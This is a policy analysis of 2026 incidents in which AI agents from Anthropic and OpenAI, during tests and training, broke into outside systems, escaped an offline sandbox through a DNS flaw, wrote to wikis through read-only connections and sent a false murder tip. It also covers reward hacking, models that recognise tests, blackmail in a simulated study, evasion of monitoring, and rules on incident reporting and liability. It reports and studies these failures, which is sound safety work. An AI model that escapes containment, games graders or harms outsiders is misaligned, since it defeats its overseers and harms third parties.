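The January incident comes closest to what advocates of early exposure hope for. Opus 4.6, the oldest of the four models, had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to end the exercise eight times before and during the attack, but the stop command didn't work. If Anthropic had noticed at the time, it could have repaired the command and checked whether Irregular's other exercises were really offline. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. Acting on the weakest model's failure would then have protected outsiders from the stronger models, even if Anthropic had learned nothing about how Mythos 5 reasons.

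In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work. METR suspected that the model had other worrying behaviours that nobody had detected, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for several weeks without a major incident. By then, an early version of the model had broken into a stranger's machine during a test, but nobody at Anthropic found the incident until August. METR's inference may still have been sound for the public version, which had safeguards that the test lacked. But the lack of major incidents in public use revealed very little about how the model behaved in testing.

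### Decisions after the warnings

Anthropic acted on some warnings before it knew that its models had harmed anyone. In February, it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model showed signs of reward hacking, such as writing comments to a reviewer who didn't exist. In April, the company stopped changing its training environments for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of those it was using. It also moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. But Anthropic says it overlooked evaluations during this effort, especially those that outside companies ran, and the January break-in had happened in one of those.

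In response to the July discoveries, Anthropic stopped outside security tests of unreleased models for about a month, according to Business Today's *Anthropic resumes Claude testing after real world hacks*. It also suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. When it resumed the tests, it required outside evaluators to check that each exercise had a solution, state its limits as instructions, and monitor every run as it happened. AISI ended its own test within an hour of the first alert and now requires a specific reason before it gives an agent internet access. These rules follow from the incidents, and they should apply to stronger models about as well as to the ones that failed.

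In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release. On 20 September, an agent in training got past limits on its internet access, and OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The August pause had not prevented another similar failure within weeks.

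OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope during internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is the best example of a warning changing a costly decision. It also shows the limits of learning from earlier models. The summer's incidents had given OpenAI good reason to check whether agents exceed their authority, but hadn't enabled it to train a successor that reliably stayed within its authority. In October, both companies went further and took frontier training off the live internet.

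Later results are consistent with some learning at OpenAI and Anthropic. Gray Swan's tests, reported in December, measured how often models engage in reward hacking. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8% of cases across 25 scenarios, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 did so in about 51% of cases, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in about 63%. Without results for earlier models on the same test, we can't tell how much OpenAI and Anthropic improved after July. SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind could read about the same incidents, but that evidently wasn't enough to prevent frequent reward hacking in these two models.

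Outside testing of the newest models has also become less complete, because Anthropic did not give Mythos 5.1 to AISI before release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. AISI had seen Mythos 5 target real people, but it couldn't check in advance whether Mythos 5.1 would do the same.

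## What does cutting off the internet gain, and what does it cost?

If an agent fills in a form on a copy of a police website, no detective receives a false tip, but the developer doesn't learn how the real site would have responded. In announcements in October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each accepted this tradeoff for a different part of their work.

### What the companies decided

On 9 October Anthropic ended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It had stopped its cybersecurity tests in July, and a wider review then found that Claude had also misbehaved on ordinary websites. The Tribune reports that Anthropic also discontinued some public evaluations or moved them offline. Anthropic will keep the restriction until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable.

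Anthropic's decision applies to tests. For training, it announced it would remove or fix environments that reward workarounds, but this doesn't by itself take training offline.

On 23 October, OpenAI said that it would train its frontier models, the most advanced ones it builds, without internet access. In the statement that ETV Bharat quotes, OpenAI says it had already removed live access and built an "offline world" of stored pages before its September incident. In that incident, a model got out of the offline world by exploiting a mistake in the settings for DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. OpenAI paused frontier training, strengthened the isolation and resumed on 1 October.

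UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access* dates the September incident to 2 September, but OpenAI's own statement gives 20 September. The earlier date is probably a copying error that dropped the zero.

During training, OpenAI's models still have browsers, coding tools and other applications, but these run in sealed spaces, and agents can communicate only with approved agents. OpenAI says that training and most testing don't need the internet, so some tests may still use it. The company's own testers found gaps in the isolation.

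Both decisions leave released products online. In November, Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) advised customers on agents that run indefinitely and decide for themselves when to act. Anthropic also still offered its browser extension. OpenAI extended Dots to more subscribers in December. By then, neither company appeared to have restored live access to the work it had taken offline.

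The companies have a reason to treat products differently, since released agents have filters and approval prompts that are often missing from tests and training. But a product reaches far more websites than a test does, and its safeguards have to work on all of them.

### When access could return

Given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and the security of internet infrastructure, OpenAI believes that "the responsible approach is to conduct frontier model training with no internet access", according to Business Standard. It intends to keep the block until it has adequate safeguards against unreleased models taking unapproved actions online. InfoCom reports more specifically that OpenAI must first be able to prevent a model from gaining unauthorised access to the open internet at any time.

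Neither company's condition includes a pass mark or a date, so outsiders won't be able to tell whether it has been met. Anthropic could make its condition measurable by adding a paid database, a tip form and a page with a "do not submit" notice to its offline environment, then counting how often its blocking tool stops a model's attempts to misuse them. If the tool stopped all of 3,000 independent attempts of kinds its designers hadn't seen, Anthropic could say with 95% confidence that the tool misses no more than about 0.1% of such attempts. So far Anthropic has reported only that the tool stopped the cases the company already knew about.

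Conrad Stosz argued in TechCrunch on 9 October that independent checks are needed. Each company currently decides for itself whether its safeguards are good enough. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had some access to OpenAI for a pilot review earlier in 2026 and found several weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A promise to restore internet access once monitoring is reliable would be more credible if outsiders had tested the monitoring.

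### Building an offline web

The simplest offline web environment is a set of pages that a developer has downloaded and indexed in advance. When an agent runs a search, the harness searches the index, and when the agent follows a link, the harness returns the stored copy. If nobody saved the page, the agent gets an error. OpenAI's offline world is a very large collection of this kind, with applications added.

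An agent can read a restaurant's menu on a saved page but can't book a table. *World of Bits*, a 2017 paper by researchers at OpenAI and Stanford, partly solved this by recording the traffic between a browser and a real website and playing it back to the agent. This works if the agent does something close to what was recorded, but if it picks a different date, the recording may not contain a response. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent descends from that project, and its developers called the computer-use part "World of Bits 2", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*.

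To let an agent complete a booking offline, a developer has to build a working replica of the site with its own database. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) did this for a shop, a discussion forum and a site where programmers share code, among others. When an agent places an order in the shop, the order appears in the shop's records, so the researchers can check whether the agent bought the right thing and then reset the site for the next attempt.

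Besides being safer, replicas make training easier. Edward Sun, who worked on ChatGPT agent, told an interviewer that OpenAI can reliably train a model on any task whose result it can grade. In a replica shop, a developer can easily grade the result by checking the database, but a real shop won't let a developer inspect its records. The Decoder reports that OpenAI trains agents across hundreds of thousands of virtual machines at once. Each machine can have its own copy of a restaurant's booking system, but no real restaurant could cope with that many trial bookings.

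Building and protecting these environments takes considerable work. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer wrote in September that training needs many different resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments. He was responding to critics who told him simply to disconnect the models. InfoCom reports that he received five to ten such comments on almost every post. OpenAI did largely disconnect them, but the range of tools and people he described made this complicated. The company also kept some connections for measurement, logging and authentication after July, and it now reserves substantial computing power for attacking its own defences.

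### What a copy leaves out

Sydney Von Arx pointed out in TechCrunch on 9 October that useful agents are hard to develop offline. Much of the difficulty comes from parts of the web that a developer can't download.

A replica can include logins with invented users and passwords, for example, but a real bank may send a code to the customer's phone or lock the account because the visitor types too evenly. An agent that has practised only on simple login pages may keep trying after a lockout and make the problem worse.

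Real pages also change, sometimes while an agent is using them. Someone else may book the last table for four while the agent is comparing menus, or the restaurant may have moved its booking button since the developer saved the page. Developers can add random changes to a replica, but they have to guess which changes matter. The replica also lacks any page published after it was made, and a user may want an agent specifically to find new information.

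Other people are harder to reproduce. When an agent emails a shop about a missing parcel, the employee may misunderstand, ask for a photograph or offer half the refund. Developers often use a second language model to play the employee. The replies vary, but a capable agent may notice that a model wrote them, as some of Anthropic's newer models may have done in the company's simulated tests.

The biggest thing offline training leaves out is the consequences of an agent's actions. Training on a copy of a police website keeps an agent's false statements from reaching the police, but it doesn't teach the agent not to submit them. Nobody is harmed, so nobody complains, and the program that grades the run will record a false statement as harmful only if its designers anticipated it. If the task was "fill in an example form" and the grader checks that every field is full, a false tip could earn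 a perfect score, and reinforcement learning would then encourage more like it.

### Do offline results predict live ones?

Researchers often compare web agents by the share of a fixed set of tasks they complete. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) raised serious doubts about such scores. The researchers wrote 300 tasks on 136 real websites and had people judge the results. The agent Browser Use completed about 30% of the tasks, though its developers had reported about 89% on an older set called WebVoyager. OpenAI's Operator completed about 61%, compared with 87% on the older set.

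With 300 tasks, chance would explain a difference of only about five or six percentage points either way, so the drop is real. But it doesn't measure what agents lose by working offline, because WebVoyager also uses live websites. WebVoyager's tasks were easier and came from only 15 sites, and an agent could solve about half of them mainly by using Google. The agents in the study are also long out of date. The study still shows that a narrow set of tasks can make an agent look far more competent than it is, and offline environments tend to be narrow because each site takes work to copy.

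In *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024), Zheng, Gou and colleagues found that agents did better on live websites than on saved pages. The saved pages included only the route a person had taken through each task, so the test counted any other route as a mistake. On a live site, an agent that opened the wrong menu could go back and try again.

So an offline score can be too low or too high, depending on how the environment was built. Tests on saved pages penalize harmless detours, which lowers the score, while a tidy replica raises it by leaving out the pop-ups and broken buttons of the real web. Both studies measured only whether agents finish their tasks. An agent could complete 90% of its tasks in both settings and still cause far more harm online, for example because real sites have more forms it should leave alone. To measure that difference, a developer would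 have to run the same model on matched tasks offline and online and count harmful side effects. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published such a comparison.

### Models that suspect a simulation

Even a perfect copy of the internet may give misleading results if the model realises that it is a copy. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Given one record of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people. Newer models often mention in their reasoning that they may be in a test.

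Recognising a test can make a model behave better. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), a model working for a fictional company learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being evaluated. All the runs were simulated, and the researchers didn't control what the model believed, so the belief may not explain the whole difference. Still, a developer who relied on the second group of runs would have badly underestimated the danger.

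The belief can also make a model more willing to cause damage. Several of the Claude models that broke into real companies had described their targets as simulated, although that doesn't fully explain the attacks.

Training on an offline web could encourage this belief. A model that has met only copies may learn that websites are usually copies. As a rough illustration, suppose a model treats 999 in 1,000 of the websites it meets as simulated. It then sees a clue, such as a news story from this morning, that is 100 times as likely on a real site as on a copy. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the site is real:

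(0.001 × 100) / (0.001 × 100 + 0.999 × 1) ≈ 9%

Language models don't necessarily reason this way, but the calculation shows how a strong expectation can outweigh good evidence. A developer can reduce the problem by training models to act the same way whether or not a site seems real. This requires penalising careless damage to simulated sites, even though it harms no one, because the model will later bring the same habits to real sites.

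### Partial and near-total restriction

In 2022, Hilton thought developers would have to restrict a capable model's access heavily to gain much safety, while Habryka thought even mild restrictions would help. The incidents of 2026 give some support to both views.

Capable models have repeatedly got around partial restrictions. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 tried to use a local government's property map to work out where a photograph was taken. Its tool for clicking through web pages was restricted, so it found access tokens in the site's settings file and used them to fetch the map data directly from the server, according to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*. OpenAI's agents wrote to wikis through a connection the company had meant for reading.

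OpenAI says that before July it ran models' actions in sandboxes and disabled the internet for some tasks, but let models install certain software packages through an internal service. The models that attacked Hugging Face were also supposed to be isolated, but they got out by exploiting a software vulnerability. A list of permitted connections is only as safe as the weakest program on it, and a model that is good at finding software flaws can examine every one. This supports Hilton's premise, at least for models with that skill.

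But partial restriction worked better for weaker models and ordinary mistakes. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent its false tip through a public form. A harness that refused to submit forms would probably have stopped it, since nothing suggests that it would have looked for another route. Restrictions may also limit damage when they fail. The model that escaped OpenAI's offline world in September gained limited access and reached an outside chatbot, which was much less serious than July's attack by hundreds of agents. OpenAI was also watching more closely by then, so the difference can't be credited to isolation alone.

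Several imperfect barriers can be much better than one. In August OpenAI said it had designed its network so that breaking into a single workload or service would not be enough to reach the internet. If each of two barriers failed in one run out of 100, and the failures were unrelated, both would fail in one run out of 10,000. The benefit shrinks if the same skill defeats both, as it might when two services share software, which is a reason to combine different kinds of barriers. Anthropic, for instance, has a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test or for unexpected internet access, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This classifier could still stop a model that had found a hole in the network.

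The evidence therefore fits a position between Hilton's and Habryka's. Partial restriction is useful for weak models and as one barrier among several, but for a model that can find new software flaws, a developer probably needs something close to complete isolation and should expect it to leak occasionally. Hilton concluded that the drawbacks of heavy restriction outweighed its benefits. OpenAI has now accepted many of those drawbacks, including an 11-day pause, and continued to train its most capable models.

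The decisions also bear on Christiano's worry that people would tolerate a more capable model as long as it stayed in a box. OpenAI resumed frontier training after strengthening its containment. It decides whether to proceed using safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and these now include attacks on its own defences. This could be sound engineering, since OpenAI would otherwise train the same models with weaker containment. It would confirm Christiano's fear only if good containment led OpenAI to train a model whose behaviour would otherwise have made the company stop.

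### Where a model first meets the real web

If developers train and test a model entirely on copies of websites and then release it with live access, the public will be the first to see how it behaves on real sites. How much this matters depends on the size of the release. Suppose that once in every 10,000 sessions, a real site causes a harmful mistake that never appeared offline. A trial with 1,000 users, each running one session a day, would produce about one such mistake every ten days, and the developer could stop the trial after the first. Muse had about 2.8 million downloads in two weeks. If that many people each ran one session a day, there would be about 280 such mistakes on the first day.

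Developers can avoid such a sudden change without returning to live training. Their own staff can use the finished model first, with the product's safeguards switched on. OpenAI did this with its long-running model in July and discovered failures that its tests had missed. Developers could also pay some website owners to let an agent use their real sites, with real stock and employees, and compensate them for any mistakes it makes. Neither group would be typical of the public, but both would have agreed to take part. Anthropic's October rule doesn't prevent staff use, but it removes the live evaluations that could have come before staff use.

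The incidents suggest that developers can discover some of the same mistakes offline. Anthropic found the false police tip by reading its own transcripts, which would have contained the same words if the form had been a copy. Live access therefore exposed the police to the mistake without teaching Anthropic anything it couldn't have learned from a replica. A replica with the same misleading layout would probably also have revealed the mistake of the model that submitted a form several times because it expected another confirmation page.

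Offline tests would have been less likely to reveal how Claude Mythos Preview used a flaw on a university's server, because the offline copy of the server would have needed the same flaw or one that engineers had planted to see what the model would do. An offline test could have revealed that OpenAI's agents leave messages on wikis, but only if it included a wiki they could edit. Now that these behaviors are known, engineers can build offline tests for them. The remaining argument for live access is that it could reveal failures nobody has thought to test for, which would help a developer only if someone noticed them.

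## Is harm to outsiders noticed, reported and made good?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its agents were responsible, according to OpenAI's technical report and coverage in Fortune. It was unusual for the victim to notice first; in most of the year's other known cases, the developer told the affected organisation what had happened, sometimes months later.

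### How long it took

| Case | Act | Developer's discovery | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into a third party's machine | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| Three Claude models break into three organisations | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| Claude sends 20 visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October |
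| OpenAI's agents reach non-public Medicare files | June | August | 10 September | September |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face already knew | 16 July |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends a false murder tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |

Most of the delay usually came before the developer knew about the incident. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false tip and another nine to tell the Philadelphia police, according to the dates in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a faster response in July, when a review that began on a Thursday found all three break-ins the next day and led to calls to the victims on the Monday. OpenAI discovered the access to the Medicare files in August and told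 Australia between ten days and six weeks later.

The victims had little chance of noticing the harm themselves. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had detected nothing, although in the most serious case Claude had entered a database with several hundred rows of live data. PyPI, the public library where Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious software, removed the package automatically after about an hour. That stopped it from spreading, but the owners of the 15 affected systems could not learn from the removal whose model had written it. The false tip to the Philadelphia police sat in a spam folder for nearly 12 weeks, and they found it only after meeting Anthropic, according to Shore News Network's *AI Is Now Reporting Fake Murders in Philadelphia*.

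Live monitoring can greatly shorten these delays. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute ended its July test within an hour of the first alert about Mythos 5 and published its findings on 4 August. Anthropic also watched some of its own high-risk evaluations live, but admits that for the rest it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A sample covering 5% of runs would have a one in 20 chance of including any given bad run, and only about a 19% chance of including at least one of the four runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company.

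### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic started looking for break-ins because OpenAI had disclosed one on 21 July. It began with 141,006 cybersecurity runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents across six of those runs. To save time, it had used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set from runs that also had internet access. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that Anthropic came across the missed set in August while gathering material for METR's independent investigation. The set contained the January break-in. METR's investigation therefore helped uncover a case before it produced any findings, because Anthropic had to assemble complete records for it.

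The second search, of about 481 million transcripts, included training environments, the logs of agents working for other agents, and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access narrowed these to 9.2 million, which Anthropic had Claude review. A person spending one minute on each would need roughly 77 working years, so some automated review was unavoidable.

The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious, which is reassuring, but four cases are a small test. A search that detects each break-in with a probability of only 0.47 would still find all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05), so this result is statistically compatible with a search that misses about half of all break-ins. The test was also easy, because Anthropic already knew what these four looked like when it designed the search. The company could get a better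 estimate by planting invented break-ins among the transcripts. If the search found all of 300 varied examples, Anthropic could be 95% confident that the search misses no more than about 1% of cases like them.

A search that passed this test could still miss some failures. An agent may reach an outside system through an approved internal service without a public address appearing in its log, and the first scan would then discard the transcript. The reviewing model may also accept the agent's account of what it was doing. SecurityWeek reports that in the January case, Claude described the systems it attacked as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning, and raised the possibility that they belonged to an unrelated party in only 1%. A reviewer looking for an admission that the agent had attacked an outsider would therefore have found very little.

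A search for serious break-ins can also miss lesser harm. Anthropic published its results on 9 September and discovered the false murder tip 19 days later. Either the tip's transcript wasn't among the 481 million searched, or the search didn't treat the tip as comparable to a break-in. A transcript also ends when the agent stops, so it may show that Claude pressed "submit" but not whether a detective then spent a week following up the tip.

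### What outsiders found

Outside investigators revealed that OpenAI's agents had used a German wiki, and six of the investigators later identified ten more websites where the agents had left messages, ITPro reports, citing Reuters. Transluce, a lab that studies AI systems, recorded agents that it presumed were OpenAI's making a crude, unsuccessful attack on the US Education Department's website, according to the Russian news site The Insider.

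Wiki edits are public and stay in the page history, so anyone with enough patience can find them. Only Anthropic and the Philadelphia police could have found the false tip, and outsiders can't find commands that an agent runs on a private server either. Outsiders also have trouble proving who sent an agent. Transluce could only presume that OpenAI was responsible, whereas OpenAI can check its own logs.

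OpenAI told ITPro that it was reviewing cases according to the type and severity of their effect on third parties, and was also examining less severe abuse such as spam. This order is sensible for a company with thousands of possible cases, but the owner of a small wiki may wait longest for an explanation, even if OpenAI's agents are the largest problem the site has ever had.

### Would the law have required a report?

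The EU AI Act requires the providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with what it calls systemic risk, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other incident that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
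- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The false police tip led to none of these because the spam filter caught it. The definition doesn't cover near misses, so no report was due. If detectives had acted on the tip and wrongly detained someone in an EU country, the third item might have applied.

The Medicare case comes closer to requiring a report, but OpenAI probably didn't owe the AI Office one under the Act itself. If the files identified patients, their exposure could involve the right to data protection, but the Act refers to duties under EU law, which will seldom protect Australian patients from an American company. The Act also excludes research and testing before a model's release, except for testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that reaches a live website by accident doesn't clearly fit either description.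 The EU's voluntary code for these models, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, is stricter about hacking and asks for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. If the Medicare access counts as serious and the code covers a model still under test, notice on 10 September probably came too late.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers have 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

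- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

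SB 53 calls a risk catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The false tip falls far short of this. It hurt nobody, and Claude could have misled only the police, while the law's deception clause covers deceiving the developer. The Medicare access caused no known injury either, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents had deceived the company in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. Reading files that should have been private doesn't meet that test by itself. The Hugging Face attack comes closer, since hundreds of agents coordinated on a board their developer had not approved.

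New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not require a report of either case. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, which could include a model acting without a user's request. Such an incident counted only if it also provided demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. A false tip provides no such evidence, though agents that can enter a government health portal might, depending on how they got in. Later amendments brought the Act closer to California's wording, which makes a report of the Medicare case less likely.

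These laws focus on disasters, and most of the known harm in 2026 was much smaller. Data-breach laws cover smaller harms, but they usually make the organisation that held the data responsible for telling people, and it can't report an intrusion it hasn't detected.

The US government asked for much more on 9 October, after Anthropic described its latest incidents. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) quotes the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House body for overseeing AI, as saying that companies must disclose incidents immediately and that this "is not optional". The false tip would clearly count. But the statement doesn't define an incident or name a penalty, and it cites a memorandum of understanding with the companies rather than a statute. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026)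 reports that the force had begun work by 16 October and was still telling AI companies to report incidents.

OpenAI asked Congress in September to require prompt written notice whenever a model gets around security controls, according to The Next Web. Such a rule would probably cover the Medicare case, but it would not cover the false tip, because Haiku 4.5 used a public form without getting around any controls. The Next Web points out that these duties begin only when a company knows about an incident. A developer that never searches its logs has nothing to report. To protect outsiders, a law would therefore also need to make companies record what their agents do online and check those records within a set time.

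### The argument for voluntary disclosure

Anthropic's July review shows what voluntary disclosure can do. OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, and by 24 July Anthropic had found three break-ins of its own, though no law required it to look. If every admission brought a fine, companies would have less reason to search old transcripts or to publish details that help their competitors avoid the same mistake. Aviation has a partial solution. American pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days to a system run by NASA can generally avoid a penalty.

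Developers also have reasons to delay or withhold details. Anthropic had to withdraw its July explanation of the break-ins, and a shorter reporting deadline could lead to more such errors. But victims mainly need to know that an intruder has been in their systems, and an explanation of the model's behaviour can come later. In October, Anthropic did not name the affected organisations, partly to avoid exposing their weaknesses to other attackers, but said it had told every government agency involved. OpenAI told ITPro that the AI industry has no clear standard for reporting this kind of misbehaviour and that the company was developing one.

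The people affected were less satisfied. The Philadelphia police objected to the delay and demanded safeguards against agents affecting city systems without the city's knowledge. They rejected the idea that their own screening made the matter less serious. Shore News Network reports that the city was also considering new regulations.

In August, Representative Greg Casar led a congressional letter, published by his office, asking Anthropic how often in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its authorised limits, and how many of those events the company had disclosed to a government, an affected party or the public. A voluntary report can easily leave out this information. In a follow-up, Casar's office complained that Anthropic had not fully answered. It still wanted to know which models and dates the 141,006 runs covered, and whether Anthropic could confirm that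 the three incidents were the only ones. The January case shows that they were not the only ones.

Official investigators can compel answers to such questions. On 30 September an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Neither the FTC nor the Australian inquiry into the Medicare access had published findings by 9 October, when Anthropic made its disclosures. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, so he has a role in both the investigation and the new reporting demand.

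### Who pays for the clean-up?

The White House told Anthropic to provide "remediation services" to the affected organisations and to any Americans harmed. Anthropic had already said in July that it was working with two of its victims to repair the damage, but didn't say whether it would pay for their time. If the developer offers nothing, a website owner would usually have to sue, and ordinary law may not help much.

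In *Intel v. Hamidi*, a former employee sent critical emails to thousands of Intel's staff. Intel complained of lost staff time, but in 2003 California's Supreme Court held that unwanted messages are not a trespass to a computer system unless they damage it or impair its working. The false police tip looks much like one of those emails. Spoiled wiki pages are more likely to count as damage, because somebody has to restore them.

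The main US law against hacking allows victims to sue, and their losses can include the cost of investigating an intrusion and restoring data. To sue on the usual grounds, a victim must have lost at least $5,000 within a year. At $50 an hour, the estimated 42 hours of work on the German wiki would cost about $2,100, so an American wiki owner with similar losses would probably not qualify. A university that paid three specialists to spend 40 hours each inspecting a server would reach $6,000 at the same rate. But either owner would also have to show that the access was unauthorised and intentional. An open wiki invites edits from strangers, and it is unclear whose intention counts when an agent chooses a method that nobody at the company ordered.

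European owners may have a better claim against some products. The EU's new product liability rules treat software as a product and let individuals claim compensation for corrupted personal data files without proving negligence. But the rules apply only to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. They may not cover an agent that damages a website during training or internal testing, which is when most of the known incidents happened.

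The people who sue over a harm aren't always victims who can show a loss. The Pulse of NH reports that a non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, filed a lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit".

More simply, developers could promise a fixed payment for verified clean-up work, whoever was at fault. A volunteer would then not have to prove negligence inside a company whose records she can't see. The promise would also give developers a financial reason to avoid causing the work. Suppose a replica of a website costs $20,000 to build and a live test would cause $30,000 of work for outsiders. A company that doesn't pay for that work saves $20,000 by testing live. If it had to pay the $30,000, it would save $10,000 by building the replica instead. Payment works less well when a confidential file is exposed, because money can't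 make the file private again.

### Risks that nobody agreed to

Advocates of early exposure can reply that people routinely impose small risks on strangers. Drivers endanger pedestrians without asking them, and most people accept this because roads are useful. If a few spoiled pages now prevent a disaster later, the lives lost by asking every website owner for permission could outweigh the property protected. But drivers need licences and insurance, and pedestrians benefit from roads too. The chemistry teacher whose wiki OpenAI's agents used had no such protection and may never use an agent.

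Medical and social research offers a stricter standard for judging AI companies' web tests, though its rules don't govern them. US rules for federally funded research let an ethics board waive consent when the risk is minimal, the study could not practicably go ahead otherwise, and the waiver doesn't harm participants' rights or welfare. Researchers should also inform people afterwards where appropriate.

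A test that only reads public pages at a modest speed would probably pass. The test that produced the false tip would fail, because Anthropic could have learned the same thing from a copy of the form, and because a false witness statement poses more than a minimal risk to anyone it might implicate. Anthropic informed the police, but only after 81 days. A developer that wants to test forms could instead pay some website owners to take part. There would then be a case for imposing risk without consent only where the harm is slight and willing owners can't provide the same information. Security tests without safeguards, in which a model may break into a stranger's database, fail on the size of the risk alone.
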